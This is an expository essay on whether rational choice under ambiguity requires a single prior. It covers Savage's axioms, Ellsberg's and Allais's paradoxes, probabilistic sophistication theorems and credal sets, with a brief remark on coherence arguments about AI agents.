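# Does rational choice under ambiguity require a single prior? Coherence arguments, probabilistic sophistication and AI agents

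## Choice when probabilities are unknown

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know all the facts that bear on its choice. Sometimes the agent knows the probabilities, as a gambler does at a fair roulette wheel. In other cases, such as when a company funds a new line of research or a general faces an unfamiliar opponent, the agent has some evidence about its chances, but the evidence does not clearly support any particular figure. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished these two situations and called measurable uncertainty "risk". Unmeasurable uncertainty, in which the relevant probabilities are themselves unknown, is now often called Knightian uncertainty or, more commonly, *ambiguity*.

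One tradition in statistics and economics holds that a rational agent that does not know the probabilities should still choose as though it had settled on some, and that a few modest rules of consistent choice are enough to prove this. Critics reply that a reasonable agent can knowingly break at least one of those rules, and that it might want to do so precisely when it faces ambiguity.

### States, acts and outcomes

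The debate's vocabulary and stock example come from Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl to make an omelet. A sixth egg, still whole, may be rotten, and the cook must either use it now or waste it. A *state* settles the facts the agent is unsure of, so there are two states, one where the egg is good and one where it is rotten. An *outcome* is what the agent ends up with. An *act* assigns an outcome to each state, so each row of the table is one act.

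| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs ruined |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

A state must settle everything relevant to the choice. If the cook also doubts whether one bad egg spoils an omelet, there are four states instead of two. An act must likewise include any later choices, so "break it into the bowl, and if that goes wrong have toast" counts as a single act. At the limit, the agent would choose one plan for its whole life, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous" as a task for any human being. He instead applied the theory to small, manageable problems, and admitted that he had no general rule for identifying such problems.

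Two sets of numbers turn such a table into a decision. A *prior* is the probability measure over states with which an agent starts, before new evidence. A probability measure gives every event (every set of states) a number from 0 to 1, gives 1 to the set of all states, and adds up: if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their probabilities. A *utility* is a number for each outcome that reflects how much the agent wants it. The *subjective expected utility* of an act f is then the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by the prior probability of the state that leads to it:

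SEU(f) = P(s₁)·U(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)·U(f(s₂)) + …

Suppose the cook values a six-egg omelet at 10, a five-egg omelet at 8 and no omelet at 0, and subtracts 1 for washing a saucer and 2 for wasting a good egg. The cook thinks the egg is 90 percent likely to be good.

- Bowl: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0
- Saucer: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8
- Throw away: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.2

The bowl is narrowly the best choice. With these utilities, it is best whenever the chance of a good egg is above 7/8. The saucer is best between 1/4 and 7/8, and below 1/4 the cook should throw the egg away.

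Now suppose the cook has no idea how old the egg is and would call any probability from 0.8 to 0.95 reasonable. The cook can't apply the formula without picking a number, and which act comes out best depends on which number in that range the cook picks.

### Assuming a prior and deriving one

A theory of choice can assume that the agent has probabilities. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from lotteries with stated odds and derived only the utilities from rules about preference. *On rereading Savage* (2021) contrasts their theorem with Savage's, which derives probability and utility together. Some theorists take a middle way by adding events with known odds to a problem whose other odds are unknown, so that comparisons between the two reveal the agent's beliefs. According to course notes from MIT, this method offers little insight into beliefs themselves, and many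 real problems have no suitable events with known odds to compare with.

The difference matters under ambiguity because a theorem that assumes probabilities cannot show that an agent without them is making a mistake. The same worry applies to some popular arguments for having probabilities at all. *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that arguments from losing bets already seem to rely on some notion of expected utility, which is most of what they should establish.

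Savage started only from preferences between acts and defined belief through bets. For example, suppose a person has a brown egg and a white egg, and will win a dollar if the one they pick turns out to be good. If they pick the brown egg, then by Savage's definition they consider it more likely to be good, even if they have no number in mind.

### Savage's axioms and what follows from them

Savage's theorem rests on six conditions on preference. (A seventh, P7, concerns only acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.)

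- P1, ordering. Of any two acts, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them, and its preferences never run in a circle.
- P2, the sure-thing principle. A preference between two acts ignores the states in which they give the same outcome. Swap that shared outcome for any other shared outcome, and the preference stays as it was.
- P3, monotonicity. If the agent prefers one outcome to another, it also prefers to have the better one in place of the worse in any event that it does not regard as virtually impossible.
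- P4, independence of beliefs from prizes. The event on which the agent would rather stake a prize does not depend on what the prize is.
- P5, nontriviality. The agent prefers at least one outcome to some other.
- P6, continuity. Suppose the agent prefers one act to another, and take any outcome, however wonderful or dreadful. The agent can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that putting this outcome into either act on any one of them leaves the preference standing.

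Most of the controversy concerns P2. Savage introduced it with the example of a businessman deciding whether to buy a property just before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing. Savage thought that no other principle of choice, except perhaps ordering, "finds such ready acceptance". *The Sure-Thing Principle*, by Baccelli and Hartmann, points out that Savage used the term "sure-thing principle" for an informal idea behind both P2 and P3, but most later writers use it for P2 alone.

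Savage defended P6, the technical axiom, by imagining a coin tossed so many times that any particular sequence of heads and tails would be extremely improbable. Adding one such sequence to one side of a bet could not change which side anyone preferred.

He then proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy all six axioms ranks acts by subjective expected utility, for one probability measure and a utility function. *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) gives a modern statement of the theorem, in which the measure is unique and the utility function is unique up to the choice of zero point and unit. Conversely, any agent that maximizes subjective expected utility satisfies P1 to P5, so rejecting any of those five axioms means rejecting the theory.

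The first five axioms imply that the agent's choices of what to bet on rank events from less to more likely, and that this ranking behaves as a ranking by probability would. For instance, if A is more likely than B, and C is incompatible with both, then "A or C" must be more likely than "B or C". P6 then lets Savage assign numerical probabilities. He divides the states into n pieces that the agent regards as very nearly equally likely, counts how many pieces together are still no more likely than the event, and divides that count by n. If the count is 333 out of 1,000, the probability is close to a third, and as n grows the fraction converges to a single value. Once every event has a probability, every act is in effect a lottery, so Savage could use von Neumann and Morgenstern's result to derive the utilities.

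A drawback of this construction is that an agent that satisfies P6 must distinguish infinitely many states. Abdellaoui and Wakker reach the same conclusion from weaker conditions, which also cover some cases with finitely many states.

Savage wanted the axioms to "police my own decisions for consistency", as a person uses logic to catch contradictions among their beliefs, more than to describe what people do. Predictions about how advanced AI agents will behave often rest on a similar claim, that coherent agents maximize expected utility. If an agent can be coherent without acting on a single prior, those predictions need a different justification.

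### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known challenge came from the economist Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Ellsberg asked people to choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV, on the color of a ball drawn at random.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
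|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

He reported that people very frequently prefer I to II and IV to III, choosing the bet with known odds both times. Bet I has exactly a 1/3 chance of winning, while the chance for bet II could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Bet IV has exactly a 2/3 chance, while the chance for bet III could be anything from 1/3 to 1.

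No single probability measure fits these choices. Write r, b and y for the probabilities that a person gives to red, black and yellow. If they prefer bet I to bet II because it offers the better chance of $100, then

r > b.

If they prefer bet IV to bet III for the same reason, then

b + y > r + y.

Subtracting y from both sides of the second inequality gives b > r, which contradicts the first. Counting balls shows the same contradiction. To prefer I, the person must treat the urn as though it held fewer than 30 black balls, and to prefer IV, fewer than 30 yellow ones. Both can't be true, because the urn holds 60 black and yellow balls in total.

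The proof assumes nothing about utilities except that $100 is better than nothing. Every bet has the same two outcomes, so attitudes to risk can't explain the pattern. The urn example therefore also counts against the weaker theory of Mark Machina and David Schmeidler, which drops expected utility but keeps a single probability measure.

These preferences violate Savage's axiom P2, the sure-thing principle. Bets I and II both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Raising that payment to $100 in both bets turns them into bets III and IV. Under the sure-thing principle, this change should make no difference, so anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV.

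Ignorance of the proportions does not by itself explain the pattern. Someone who has no reason to favour black or yellow, and so treats them as equally likely, gives each colour a probability of 1/3 and is indifferent between the bets in each pair. Someone who considers only the worst outcome is also indifferent, because that outcome is $0 for every bet. Ellsberg concluded that people were also judging how far they could trust the information behind their estimates. He called this quality of the information its ambiguity, and thought it depended on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of the evidence. In a passage Ellsberg quotes, Savage himself had complained that his theory could not make precise the difference between probabilities a person feels sure about and those they feel unsure about. One way to represent this difference is to replace the agent's single probability measure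 with a credal set, a set of measures that together represent its beliefs.

Ellsberg's own evidence for these choices was informal, and much of it came from questioning eminent colleagues. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms, Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully, and Howard Raiffa violated them but felt guilty. Some people wished to persist in their violations after reflection, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him. This is awkward for Savage's theory, because he had told readers to test each axiom by asking how they would react if they noticed themselves violating it, but a considered wish to violate a rule is not by itself an argument that the rule is wrong.

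The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes Ellsberg's pattern of choices as a robust feature of many subjects' responses, but notes that some experiments find it less often than people generally assume. It also reports a suggestion by the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that would explain the choices with a single probability measure. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet usually has a reason to, and may be able to fix the odds. A person with one precise prior that covers the motives of whoever filled the urn could therefore make Ellsberg's choices. On this account, the experimenters have misdescribed the states, and the choices do not violate P2. This seems a fair explanation of some people's choices, but not of those made by someone who fully accepts that nobody has rigged the urn and still prefers the known odds.

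In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) defend such a person more directly. They grant that P2 looks eminently rational, but object that an agent with no relevant information can satisfy the axioms only by behaving as though it had a precise probability, and any figure it adopts will be arbitrary. They think it can be more rational to admit ignorance and break an axiom, either P2 or the half of P1 that requires a preference (or indifference) between every two acts. They add that anyone who insists on all the axioms should read Savage's theorem as an impossibility result, a proof that attractive principles lead to an unacceptable conclusion.

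So the urn example does not refute the axioms, but it shows that anyone who keeps P2 has to say that people who prefer I and IV are making a mistake, and explain what the mistake is.

### Three meanings of "a unique prior"

People who ask whether rationality requires a unique prior may mean any of three claims, and someone can accept one while rejecting the others.

The main question about ambiguity, illustrated by Ellsberg's urn, is whether an agent should act on one probability measure rather than a set of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares an agent's beliefs, when represented by a set, to a committee. Each member has a precise opinion about the number of black balls, the members disagree, and the agent believes whatever the committee as a whole believes.

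A separate claim is that an agent's preferences identify its prior exactly, so that an observer who knew all of those preferences could work out the prior. Mathematicians call the measure in Savage's theorem unique in this sense. The claim can fail even for an agent that has a single prior. If we see the cook break the egg straight into the bowl, then, given the utilities above, we learn only that the cook thought the chance of a good egg was at least 7/8, which is true of infinitely many priors. Savage obtained a unique prior by having the agent rank every possible act over a very rich set of events, but not every theorem establishes uniqueness. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, discuss a theorem by Ethan Bolker in which the agent's preferences do not determine a single probability function. Uniqueness matters a lot for judging the theorems, but much less for deciding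 whether an agent may act on a set of measures.

The strongest claim is that all rational agents with the same evidence share the same prior. Savage called this the "necessary" view of probability. He did not believe it, though he admitted that he had no strong argument against it. His axioms do not establish it, because they constrain how an agent's preferences fit together but leave open what it believes. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless. That person will never learn otherwise, since a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, yet they violate no axiom. An agent can therefore satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still hold beliefs that most people would call irrational. Anyone who wants to defend a shared prior has to argue for it from the evidence.

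## One probability measure without expected utility

Savage's theorem proves that an agent satisfying his axioms has a single probability measure over states and ranks acts by expected utility. Someone could accept the first conclusion but doubt the second. For example, a gambler may know the odds of every bet on offer and rely on them, yet refuse to value each bet at its expected utility. In *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, Machina and Schmeidler (1992) derived a probability measure from preferences without assuming or implying that the agent maximizes expected utility.

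To do so, they gave up the sure-thing principle (P2), the axiom that Ellsberg's choices violate. The axiom they put in its place also rules out those choices.

### Allais's lotteries

The best-known reason for doubting expected utility applies even when the probabilities are known. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices between lotteries with stated odds. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth 2023) gives a version in which the first choice is between a million dollars for certain (K) and a lottery with an 89 percent chance of one million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing (L). The second is between an 11 percent chance of one million (M) and a 10 percent chance of five million (N). Some people prefer K to L and N to M. They want the certain million when they can have it, but go for the larger prize when they will probably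 win nothing anyway.

A draw from 100 numbered tickets turns these lotteries into acts.

| Act | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| M | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| N | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

K and L pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. Replacing that shared million with nothing turns K into M and L into N, so under the sure-thing principle anyone who prefers K to L should also prefer M to N. Expected utility leads to the same contradiction. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring K to L requires

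0.11·U($1 million) > 0.10·U($5 million),

and preferring N to M requires the reverse.

These people have no doubt about the odds. As Neth points out, they presumably use their probabilities to decide which lottery they prefer, so it would be strange to conclude from their choices that they have no probabilities. A definite rule can also generate their preferences. Suppose an agent assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to $0, $1 million and $5 million. To value a lottery, it starts with the utility of the worst outcome. For each step up to a better outcome, it then adds the gain in utility multiplied by the *square* of the chance of doing at least that well.

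- K: 1
- L: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- M: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- N: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

The agent prefers K to L and N to M, as Allais predicted. Squaring turns the drop from certainty to 99 percent into a drop of 0.0199, and the drop from 11 to 10 percent into a drop of only 0.0021. The philosopher Lara Buchak has argued that preferences like these can be rational. Whether or not she is right, this agent has one probability measure and doesn't maximize expected utility.

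### Ranking acts by their distributions

Machina and Schmeidler's name for this combination is *probabilistic sophistication*. A probabilistically sophisticated agent has a single probability measure P over states, and ranks acts only by the probability distributions over outcomes that P gives them. Epstein and Zhang (2000), in *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events*, describe this as a two-stage procedure. The agent first uses P to translate the act into a lottery. If the act yields outcome x₁ in event E₁, x₂ in event E₂ and so on, then the lottery yields x₁ with probability P(E₁), x₂ with probability P(E₂) and so on. The agent then values the lottery with some function V:

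value of the act = V(x₁, P(E₁); x₂, P(E₂); …)

Any two acts that lead to the same lottery are therefore equally good. If the agent thinks that rain tomorrow is exactly as likely as heads on a fair coin, it must be indifferent between winning $100 if it rains and winning $100 on heads, even if it knows much less about the weather than about the coin.

Expected utility is the special case in which V is linear in the probabilities, so that moving one percentage point of probability from one given outcome to another always changes the value by the same amount. V need not be linear, but it must be continuous and must respect *first-order stochastic dominance*. One distribution dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of doing at least that well. Neth's example has two lotteries:

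| Lottery | $12 | $14 | $90 | $96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 5% | – | 90% |
| Second | 10% | – | 5% | 85% |

The first gives a 95 percent chance of at least $14, against 90 percent for the second. The chance of at least $90 is the same for both, and the chance of $96 is again higher for the first. So the first dominates, and V must rank it higher. (In an experiment by Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete, most subjects chose the second.)

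Frank Knight seems to have believed that people behave this way. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, quote him as holding that for a one-time event there is "no difference for conduct" between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty, because the individual forms an estimate and then treats it like any other probability. On their reading, Knight's distinction was about whether objective probabilities exist, and he never doubted that people had subjective ones. The term "Knightian uncertainty" is now used mostly for agents who act differently under risk and uncertainty, although Knight thought nobody did so.

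### The theorem and its new axiom

Machina and Schmeidler kept four of Savage's axioms unchanged: ordering (P1), monotonicity (P3), nontriviality (P5) and continuity (P6). They dropped the sure-thing principle and replaced P4 with a stronger axiom, *strong comparative probability* (P4*).

Savage's P4 requires that the choice of event to bet on not depend on the prize, but it covers only bets with two outcomes. P4* extends this requirement to acts that may have any outcomes in the remaining states. Let A and B be events that cannot both happen, let x be a better outcome than y and x′ a better outcome than y′, and let f and g be any two acts.

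| Act | On A | On B | In all other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | as in f |
| 2 | y | x | as in f |
| 3 | x′ | y′ | as in g |
| 4 | y′ | x′ | as in g |

Under P4*, if the agent finds act 1 at least as good as act 2, then it finds act 3 at least as good as act 4.

Acts 1 and 2 differ only in which of the two events gives the better outcome. An agent that prefers act 1 wants the better outcome on A, and the natural explanation is that it thinks A is more likely than B. P4* requires the agent to keep preferring the better outcome on A, whatever the two outcomes are and whatever happens when neither A nor B occurs.

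Machina and Schmeidler assumed less than Savage did, because any agent that satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies P4*. Suppose the agent finds act 1 at least as good as act 2. By the sure-thing principle, its preference stays the same if we replace the outcomes in all states outside A and B with y, which leaves two simple bets, one on A and one on B. By P4, the preference also stays the same if we change the prizes from x and y to x′ and y′. By the sure-thing principle again, it stays the same if we then fill in the other states with the outcomes of g.

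Machina and Siniscalchi note that an agent can still satisfy either P4* or the sure-thing principle without the other. The agent that squares its chances satisfies P4* but violates the sure-thing principle. An agent whose utilities depend on the state can do the reverse. Suppose someone thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, and would rather win an umbrella if it rains and an ice cream if it stays dry. If they add up values state by state, they satisfy the sure-thing principle, but they violate P4* because the event they want to stake a prize on changes with the prize.

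The theorem is that an agent satisfies P1, P3, P4*, P5 and P6 if and only if it is probabilistically sophisticated, with a function V that is continuous and respects dominance. The measure P is unique. When Chew and Sagi (2005) restate the result in *Event Exchangeability*, they add that P is convex-ranged, which means that every event has parts of every smaller probability.

### From bets to a measure

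The proof first defines an event A as at least as likely as B for the agent if the agent finds a bet on A at least as good as a bet on B with the same prizes. P4* ensures that this ranking of events doesn't depend on the prizes, and P1 ensures that it is complete and transitive.

This ranking must also add up as probabilities do, so adding to both A and B an event C that overlaps neither must not change which is likelier. Savage's proof uses the sure-thing principle for this step, and here P4* replaces it. Take x as the prize and y as the consolation, and let f pay the consolation on C while g pays the prize there. The agent's preference for having the prize on A stays the same when g replaces f, so the two enlarged events are ranked in the same order as the original ones. If A and B overlap, the two bets pay the same on the overlap, so the comparison depends only on the parts that A and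 B do not share.

Savage's method then turns the ranking into numerical probabilities by counting equally likely pieces, which P6 makes possible. Neth compares this to measuring a shape's area by drawing it on squared paper and counting the squares it covers. A finer grid gives a closer estimate.

The grid is also why only one measure fits. Suppose the agent finds rain tomorrow at least as likely as 300 of 1,000 equally likely pieces, but less likely than 301. Any measure that agrees with its ranking must give each piece 1/1,000, and so put the probability of rain between 0.300 and 0.301. Two such measures could therefore differ by at most 1/1,000. The same argument works with a million pieces, or any other number, so they cannot differ at all.

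This argument does not depend on the shape of V. For a bet with only two prizes, respecting dominance means preferring a higher chance of the better prize. Every agent that does so ranks the bets in the same order as their probabilities, whether V is linear or curves sharply near certainty. Finding P does not require expected utility because the method uses only the agent's ranking of bets, not how much it prefers one to another.

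Frank Ramsey's older method, from 1926, does ask by how much. He looked for a sure outcome m that the agent finds exactly as good as a bet that pays b if an event happens and w if it doesn't, and took the event's probability to be

(U(m) − U(w)) / (U(b) − U(w)).

Ramsey's formula is correct if the agent maximizes expected utility, but not if it squares its chances. Such an agent values a bet on heads with a fair coin at a quarter of the way from w to b, and it values a bet on tails the same. The formula would then give heads and tails a probability of 1/4 each, which don't add up to 1. Comparing the two bets gives the right answer, because the agent is indifferent between them and so heads and tails each have a probability of 1/2.

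So far the proof has used only two-prize bets, which are not enough to establish the theorem. Sarin and Wakker (2000), in *Cumulative dominance and probabilistic sophistication*, credit Machina and Schmeidler with showing that one measure can fit all of an agent's bets even though the agent is not probabilistically sophisticated. Such an agent might care which of two equally likely events yields the middle prize in an act with three outcomes.

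P4* also excludes this. If the agent is indifferent between betting on A and betting on B, then applying P4* in both directions shows that it is indifferent to swapping the outcomes on A and B in *any* act. A series of such swaps can turn one act into any other with the same distribution. For example, suppose four events are equally likely, act f gives gold, silver, nothing and nothing on them in that order, and act g gives nothing, gold, silver and nothing. Swapping f's outcomes on the first and second events, and then on the first and third, turns f into g.

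1. Start with f: gold, silver, nothing, nothing.
2. Swap the outcomes on the first two events: silver, gold, nothing, nothing.
3. Swap the outcomes on the first and third events: nothing, gold, silver, nothing. This is g.

The agent is indifferent at each swap, so it is indifferent between f and g. The same method works for any two acts with the same distribution, because events can be divided into matching pieces of whatever size the swaps need. Since the agent is indifferent between all acts with the same distribution, its ranking of acts is also a ranking of distributions, which V represents. P3 ensures that V respects dominance, and P6 makes V continuous.

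### Why Ellsberg's choices violate P4*

In Ellsberg's urn, let A be "red" and B be "black". Let x and x′ be $100, and let y and y′ be $0. The only other state is "yellow", on which f pays $0 and g pays $100. Acts 1 to 4 are then Ellsberg's bets I to IV.

A person who prefers bet I to bet II wants the $100 on red when yellow pays nothing. The choice between bets III and IV differs only in that yellow pays $100. By P4*, the person should still want the $100 on red, and so should find bet III at least as good as bet IV. Most of Ellsberg's respondents preferred IV, which directly violated P4*.

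Epstein and Zhang explain the reversal by noting that the number of black balls is unknown, while the total number of black and yellow balls is known to be 60. Adding a $100 prize on yellow therefore gives the bet on black known odds and makes the odds of the bet on red unknown.

P4* does not apply to Allais's choices in this way. K pays a million on tickets 1 to 11, while L pays nothing on ticket 1 and five million on tickets 2 to 11. The two events do not swap outcomes, so we cannot infer from a choice between K and L which event the person thinks is more likely. Allais's and Ellsberg's choices both violate the sure-thing principle, but only Allais's are consistent with having a probability for every event. Machina and Siniscalchi therefore treat violations of P4*, rather than of the sure-thing principle, as the mark of an attitude to ambiguity.

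This limits what the theorem can contribute to the debate about a single prior. It refutes the view that an agent must maximize expected utility to have subjective probabilities. Karni and Vierø, in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, say it shows that a choice-based Bayesian prior exists even for agents outside subjective expected utility theory. That is correct for agents that satisfy P4*, but P4* requires them to ignore the one feature of the yellow balls that Ellsberg's respondents cared about.

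### Weaker assumptions

Later theorems removed more of the axioms. They are useful here partly because they narrow down which assumption does the work of excluding ambiguity.

In 1995 the economist Simon Grant objected to P3, the monotonicity axiom. Chew and Sagi describe his example of a mother who has one indivisible gift and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. If p is the probability that the first child gets the gift, her preferences fit the function p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. Her preferences depend only on p, so she can reasonably be said to use a single probability measure. Yet she violates P3, because she is indifferent between the two outcomes but prefers to replace one with the other in half of the states.

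Grant weakened P3 to either of two one-sided conditions. Suppose an agent would rather have x than y throughout some event. Under the first condition, getting x on part of the event and y on the rest must be better than getting y on all of it. Under the second, this mixture must be worse than getting x on all of it. The mother satisfies the first condition, because it only requires a mixture to be better than the worse of its two outcomes, so the mixture may be better than both.

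Chew and Sagi took the swap itself as their starting point. They call two non-overlapping events *exchangeable* if the agent is always indifferent to swapping the outcomes on them, whatever those outcomes are and whatever happens elsewhere. One event then counts as at least as likely as another if, leaving aside any overlap, it contains a part that is exchangeable with the other. They need three axioms besides ordering and nontriviality:

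- Of any two non-overlapping events, one must contain a part that is exchangeable with the other.
- If two events are exchangeable, and the agent adds to one of them a further event that it doesn't regard as virtually impossible, the enlarged event is not exchangeable with the other or with any part of it.
- No endless sequence of non-overlapping events exists in which each is exchangeable with the next, unless the agent regards them all as virtually impossible.

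These conditions hold if and only if there is a unique measure that represents the agent's comparisons and under which non-overlapping events are equally likely exactly when they are exchangeable. The agent is also indifferent between any two acts with the same distribution. The hard part of the proof is showing that the comparisons never form a cycle. Suppose that E were at least as likely as E′, E′ at least as likely as E″, and E″ strictly likelier than E. The agent could then remove a piece of E″ to leave a remainder that matches E, remove a matching piece of E′, remove another from E, and repeat. The cycle would remain after every removal, so the process would never stop and would produce the endless sequence that the third axiom rules out.

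Chew and Sagi's theorem does not require continuity or monotonicity, so it covers some agents that Machina and Schmeidler's theorem leaves out. One such agent ranks money lotteries by their average payoff and breaks ties in favor of the smaller variance. This agent violates P6 because, when two acts have the same average, worsening the preferred act's payoff on any event of positive probability, however small, lowers its average and reverses the preference. But the agent's preferences depend only on each act's probability distribution over payoffs, so there is no good reason to deny that it has probabilities.

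Chew and Sagi's theorem, however, does not cover the mother in Grant's example. She is indifferent between giving the first child a 0.4 chance and a 0.6 chance, since p(1 − p) is 0.24 in both cases. A 0.6 event is therefore exchangeable with its 0.4 complement, even though the 0.6 event consists of a 0.4 event plus a 0.2 event. Chew and Sagi reply that this happens only because the example has so few outcomes. If it were also possible that neither child got anything, or if the gift were chocolate that she could divide, the mother would presumably care which event was larger.

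Their approach doesn't assume P4*, but they prove that P4* follows from P3 and their first axiom. So a person who makes Ellsberg's choices and satisfies P3 must violate that axiom, which says that any two non-overlapping events are comparable through exchange. This identifies the disagreement more precisely than P4* does. For such a person, no part of "red" or "black" is a fair swap for the whole of the other event in every act.

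Neth places the weakest demands on preference, because he wants to ascribe probabilities to people who are partly irrational. Some people choose dominated lotteries. Others can't compare a career as a doctor with one as a rock star, or one complicated investment portfolio with another. They may all still have opinions about the chance of rain. He also thinks that advice to maximize expected utility is useless if the only people who have probabilities are those who already follow it.

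His axioms therefore constrain only two-prize bets.

- The agent strictly prefers at least one outcome to some other.
- Which of two events it would rather bet on does not depend on the prizes.
- For any given pair of prizes, its preferences between bets are complete and never run in a circle.
- Having the better prize for certain is at least as good as betting for it, and the bet is at least as good as having the worse prize for certain.
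- If two bets pay the better prize on different events, letting both of them also pay it on a third event, incompatible with each, leaves the preference between them as it was.
- Events are finely divisible, in the way that P6 requires.

From these assumptions, Neth derives a unique probability measure that represents the agent's bets. The agent need not respect dominance or have any preference between most acts with three or more outcomes. Neth still needs the agent to rank every event against every other by likelihood, which is a substantial demand. He acknowledges that someone might have opinions about life on Mars and about rain tomorrow, but none about which is more likely. He treats such agents as beyond the scope of his project.

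Neth also notes that Ellsberg's choices violate the axiom about adding a third event, which he calls Alternative Prize. The preference between a bet on red and a bet on black reverses when both bets also pay on yellow.

Neth's conclusion is also weaker than Machina and Schmeidler's. His measure summarizes which events the agent would rather bet on, but the agent need not use it to choose between more complicated acts, because the axioms barely constrain those choices. The theorem therefore gives a good way to measure some people's beliefs, but it is not an argument that anyone should act on a single probability measure.

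### Is P4* a demand of rationality?

The case for P4* rests on keeping beliefs separate from desires. How likely red is compared with black depends on the urn, or on the agent's evidence about it, and not on what the agent would win on yellow. A person whose preference between betting on red and betting on black changes with the yellow prize therefore appears to be letting the stakes influence their beliefs. Machina and Schmeidler (1994), in *Bayes Without Bernoulli*, argue that the essence of "Bayesian rationality" is to assign, combine and update subjective probabilities correctly, whatever one's attitude to risk. On this view, Ellsberg's preferences involve a mistake about belief, whereas Allais's are a matter of taste.

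Howard Raiffa offered a separate argument in 1961, which Machina and Siniscalchi describe as the standard one. Suppose you prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. Then presumably you would rather have a fair coin choose between I and IV than between II and III. But a coin toss between I and IV gives you an even chance of $100 whatever color is drawn, because one bet pays on red and the other pays on black or yellow. The same is true of II and III. The two coin tosses are therefore equally good, which contradicts your preference for the first.

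Many critics reject the step from preferring each bet to preferring the coin toss between them. The coin removes the ambiguity, so a person who dislikes ambiguity has a reason to value the mixture of II and III more than either bet alone. Using Raiffa's argument to defend P4* raises a further difficulty, because the step relies on the independence axiom, which says that mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportions, never changes which of them is better. People with Allais's preferences violate that axiom. A defender of P4* who has given up expected utility to allow for those preferences can't simply assume independence again in Ellsberg's case.

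The opposite answer is that P4* assumes the conclusion it is used to prove. Epstein and Zhang make this charge precise by defining an event as *unambiguous*, roughly, if changing the single outcome that an agent receives on it never reverses a preference about how to place two prizes on other events, and if the same is true of its complement. If an agent satisfies P4*, every event is unambiguous by this definition. P4* thus amounts to assuming that the agent treats no event as ambiguous, and it would be no surprise that such an agent has a probability for every event.

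The logical equivalence of the axioms and the conclusion is not by itself an objection, because every "if and only if" theorem has this feature. Sarin and Wakker make a related point about their own version, which replaces P4* with *cumulative dominance*. This condition says that if, for every outcome x, an agent considers "x or better" at least as likely under one act as under another, it must find the first act at least as good. They anticipate the objection that this is too close to what they want to prove, and answer that an axiom should be easy to understand and possible to test through choices, even if that makes the proof short. This is a reasonable defence of an axiom as a description of probabilistic sophistication, but a person who doubts that they should be probabilistically sophisticated needs a reason to accept the axiom that doesn't depend on accepting the conclusion first.

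The separation of beliefs from desires provides such a reason only for an agent that already has a definite view about whether red is likelier than black. It would be odd for that view to depend on what yellow pays, so P4* is very plausible for such an agent. But a person who makes Ellsberg's choices may have no definite view, because they may think that what they know about the urn doesn't settle the comparison. They then prefer bets I and IV because the odds of those bets are known. Their beliefs don't change between the two choices, so it is hard to accuse them of letting the stakes influence their beliefs.

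P4* therefore seems to be a genuine requirement for agents that rank all events by likelihood, but to beg the question against agents that don't. The theorem by itself gives no reason to rank all events by likelihood.

An agent that is not probabilistically sophisticated about all acts can still have probabilities for some events. Epstein and Zhang prove that an agent satisfying P3 and some further conditions has a unique measure over the events it treats as unambiguous, and is probabilistically sophisticated about acts that depend only on those events. Two events can be unambiguous even if their overlap is not. Suppose an urn holds 100 red, blue, green and white balls, of which 50 are red or blue and 50 are green or blue. "Red or blue" and "green or blue" each have a probability of 1/2, but "blue" could have any probability from 0 to 1/2. In Ellsberg's original urn, a person can likewise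 give red a probability of 1/3 and "black or yellow" a probability of 2/3 without having a probability for black.

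## Decision rules for agents with a set of probability measures

A person can know a good deal about Ellsberg's urn without assigning black a particular probability. A *credal set* can represent this knowledge by including every probability measure consistent with it. Each measure assigns probability 1/3 to red, b to black and 2/3 − b to yellow, for some b between 0 and 2/3.

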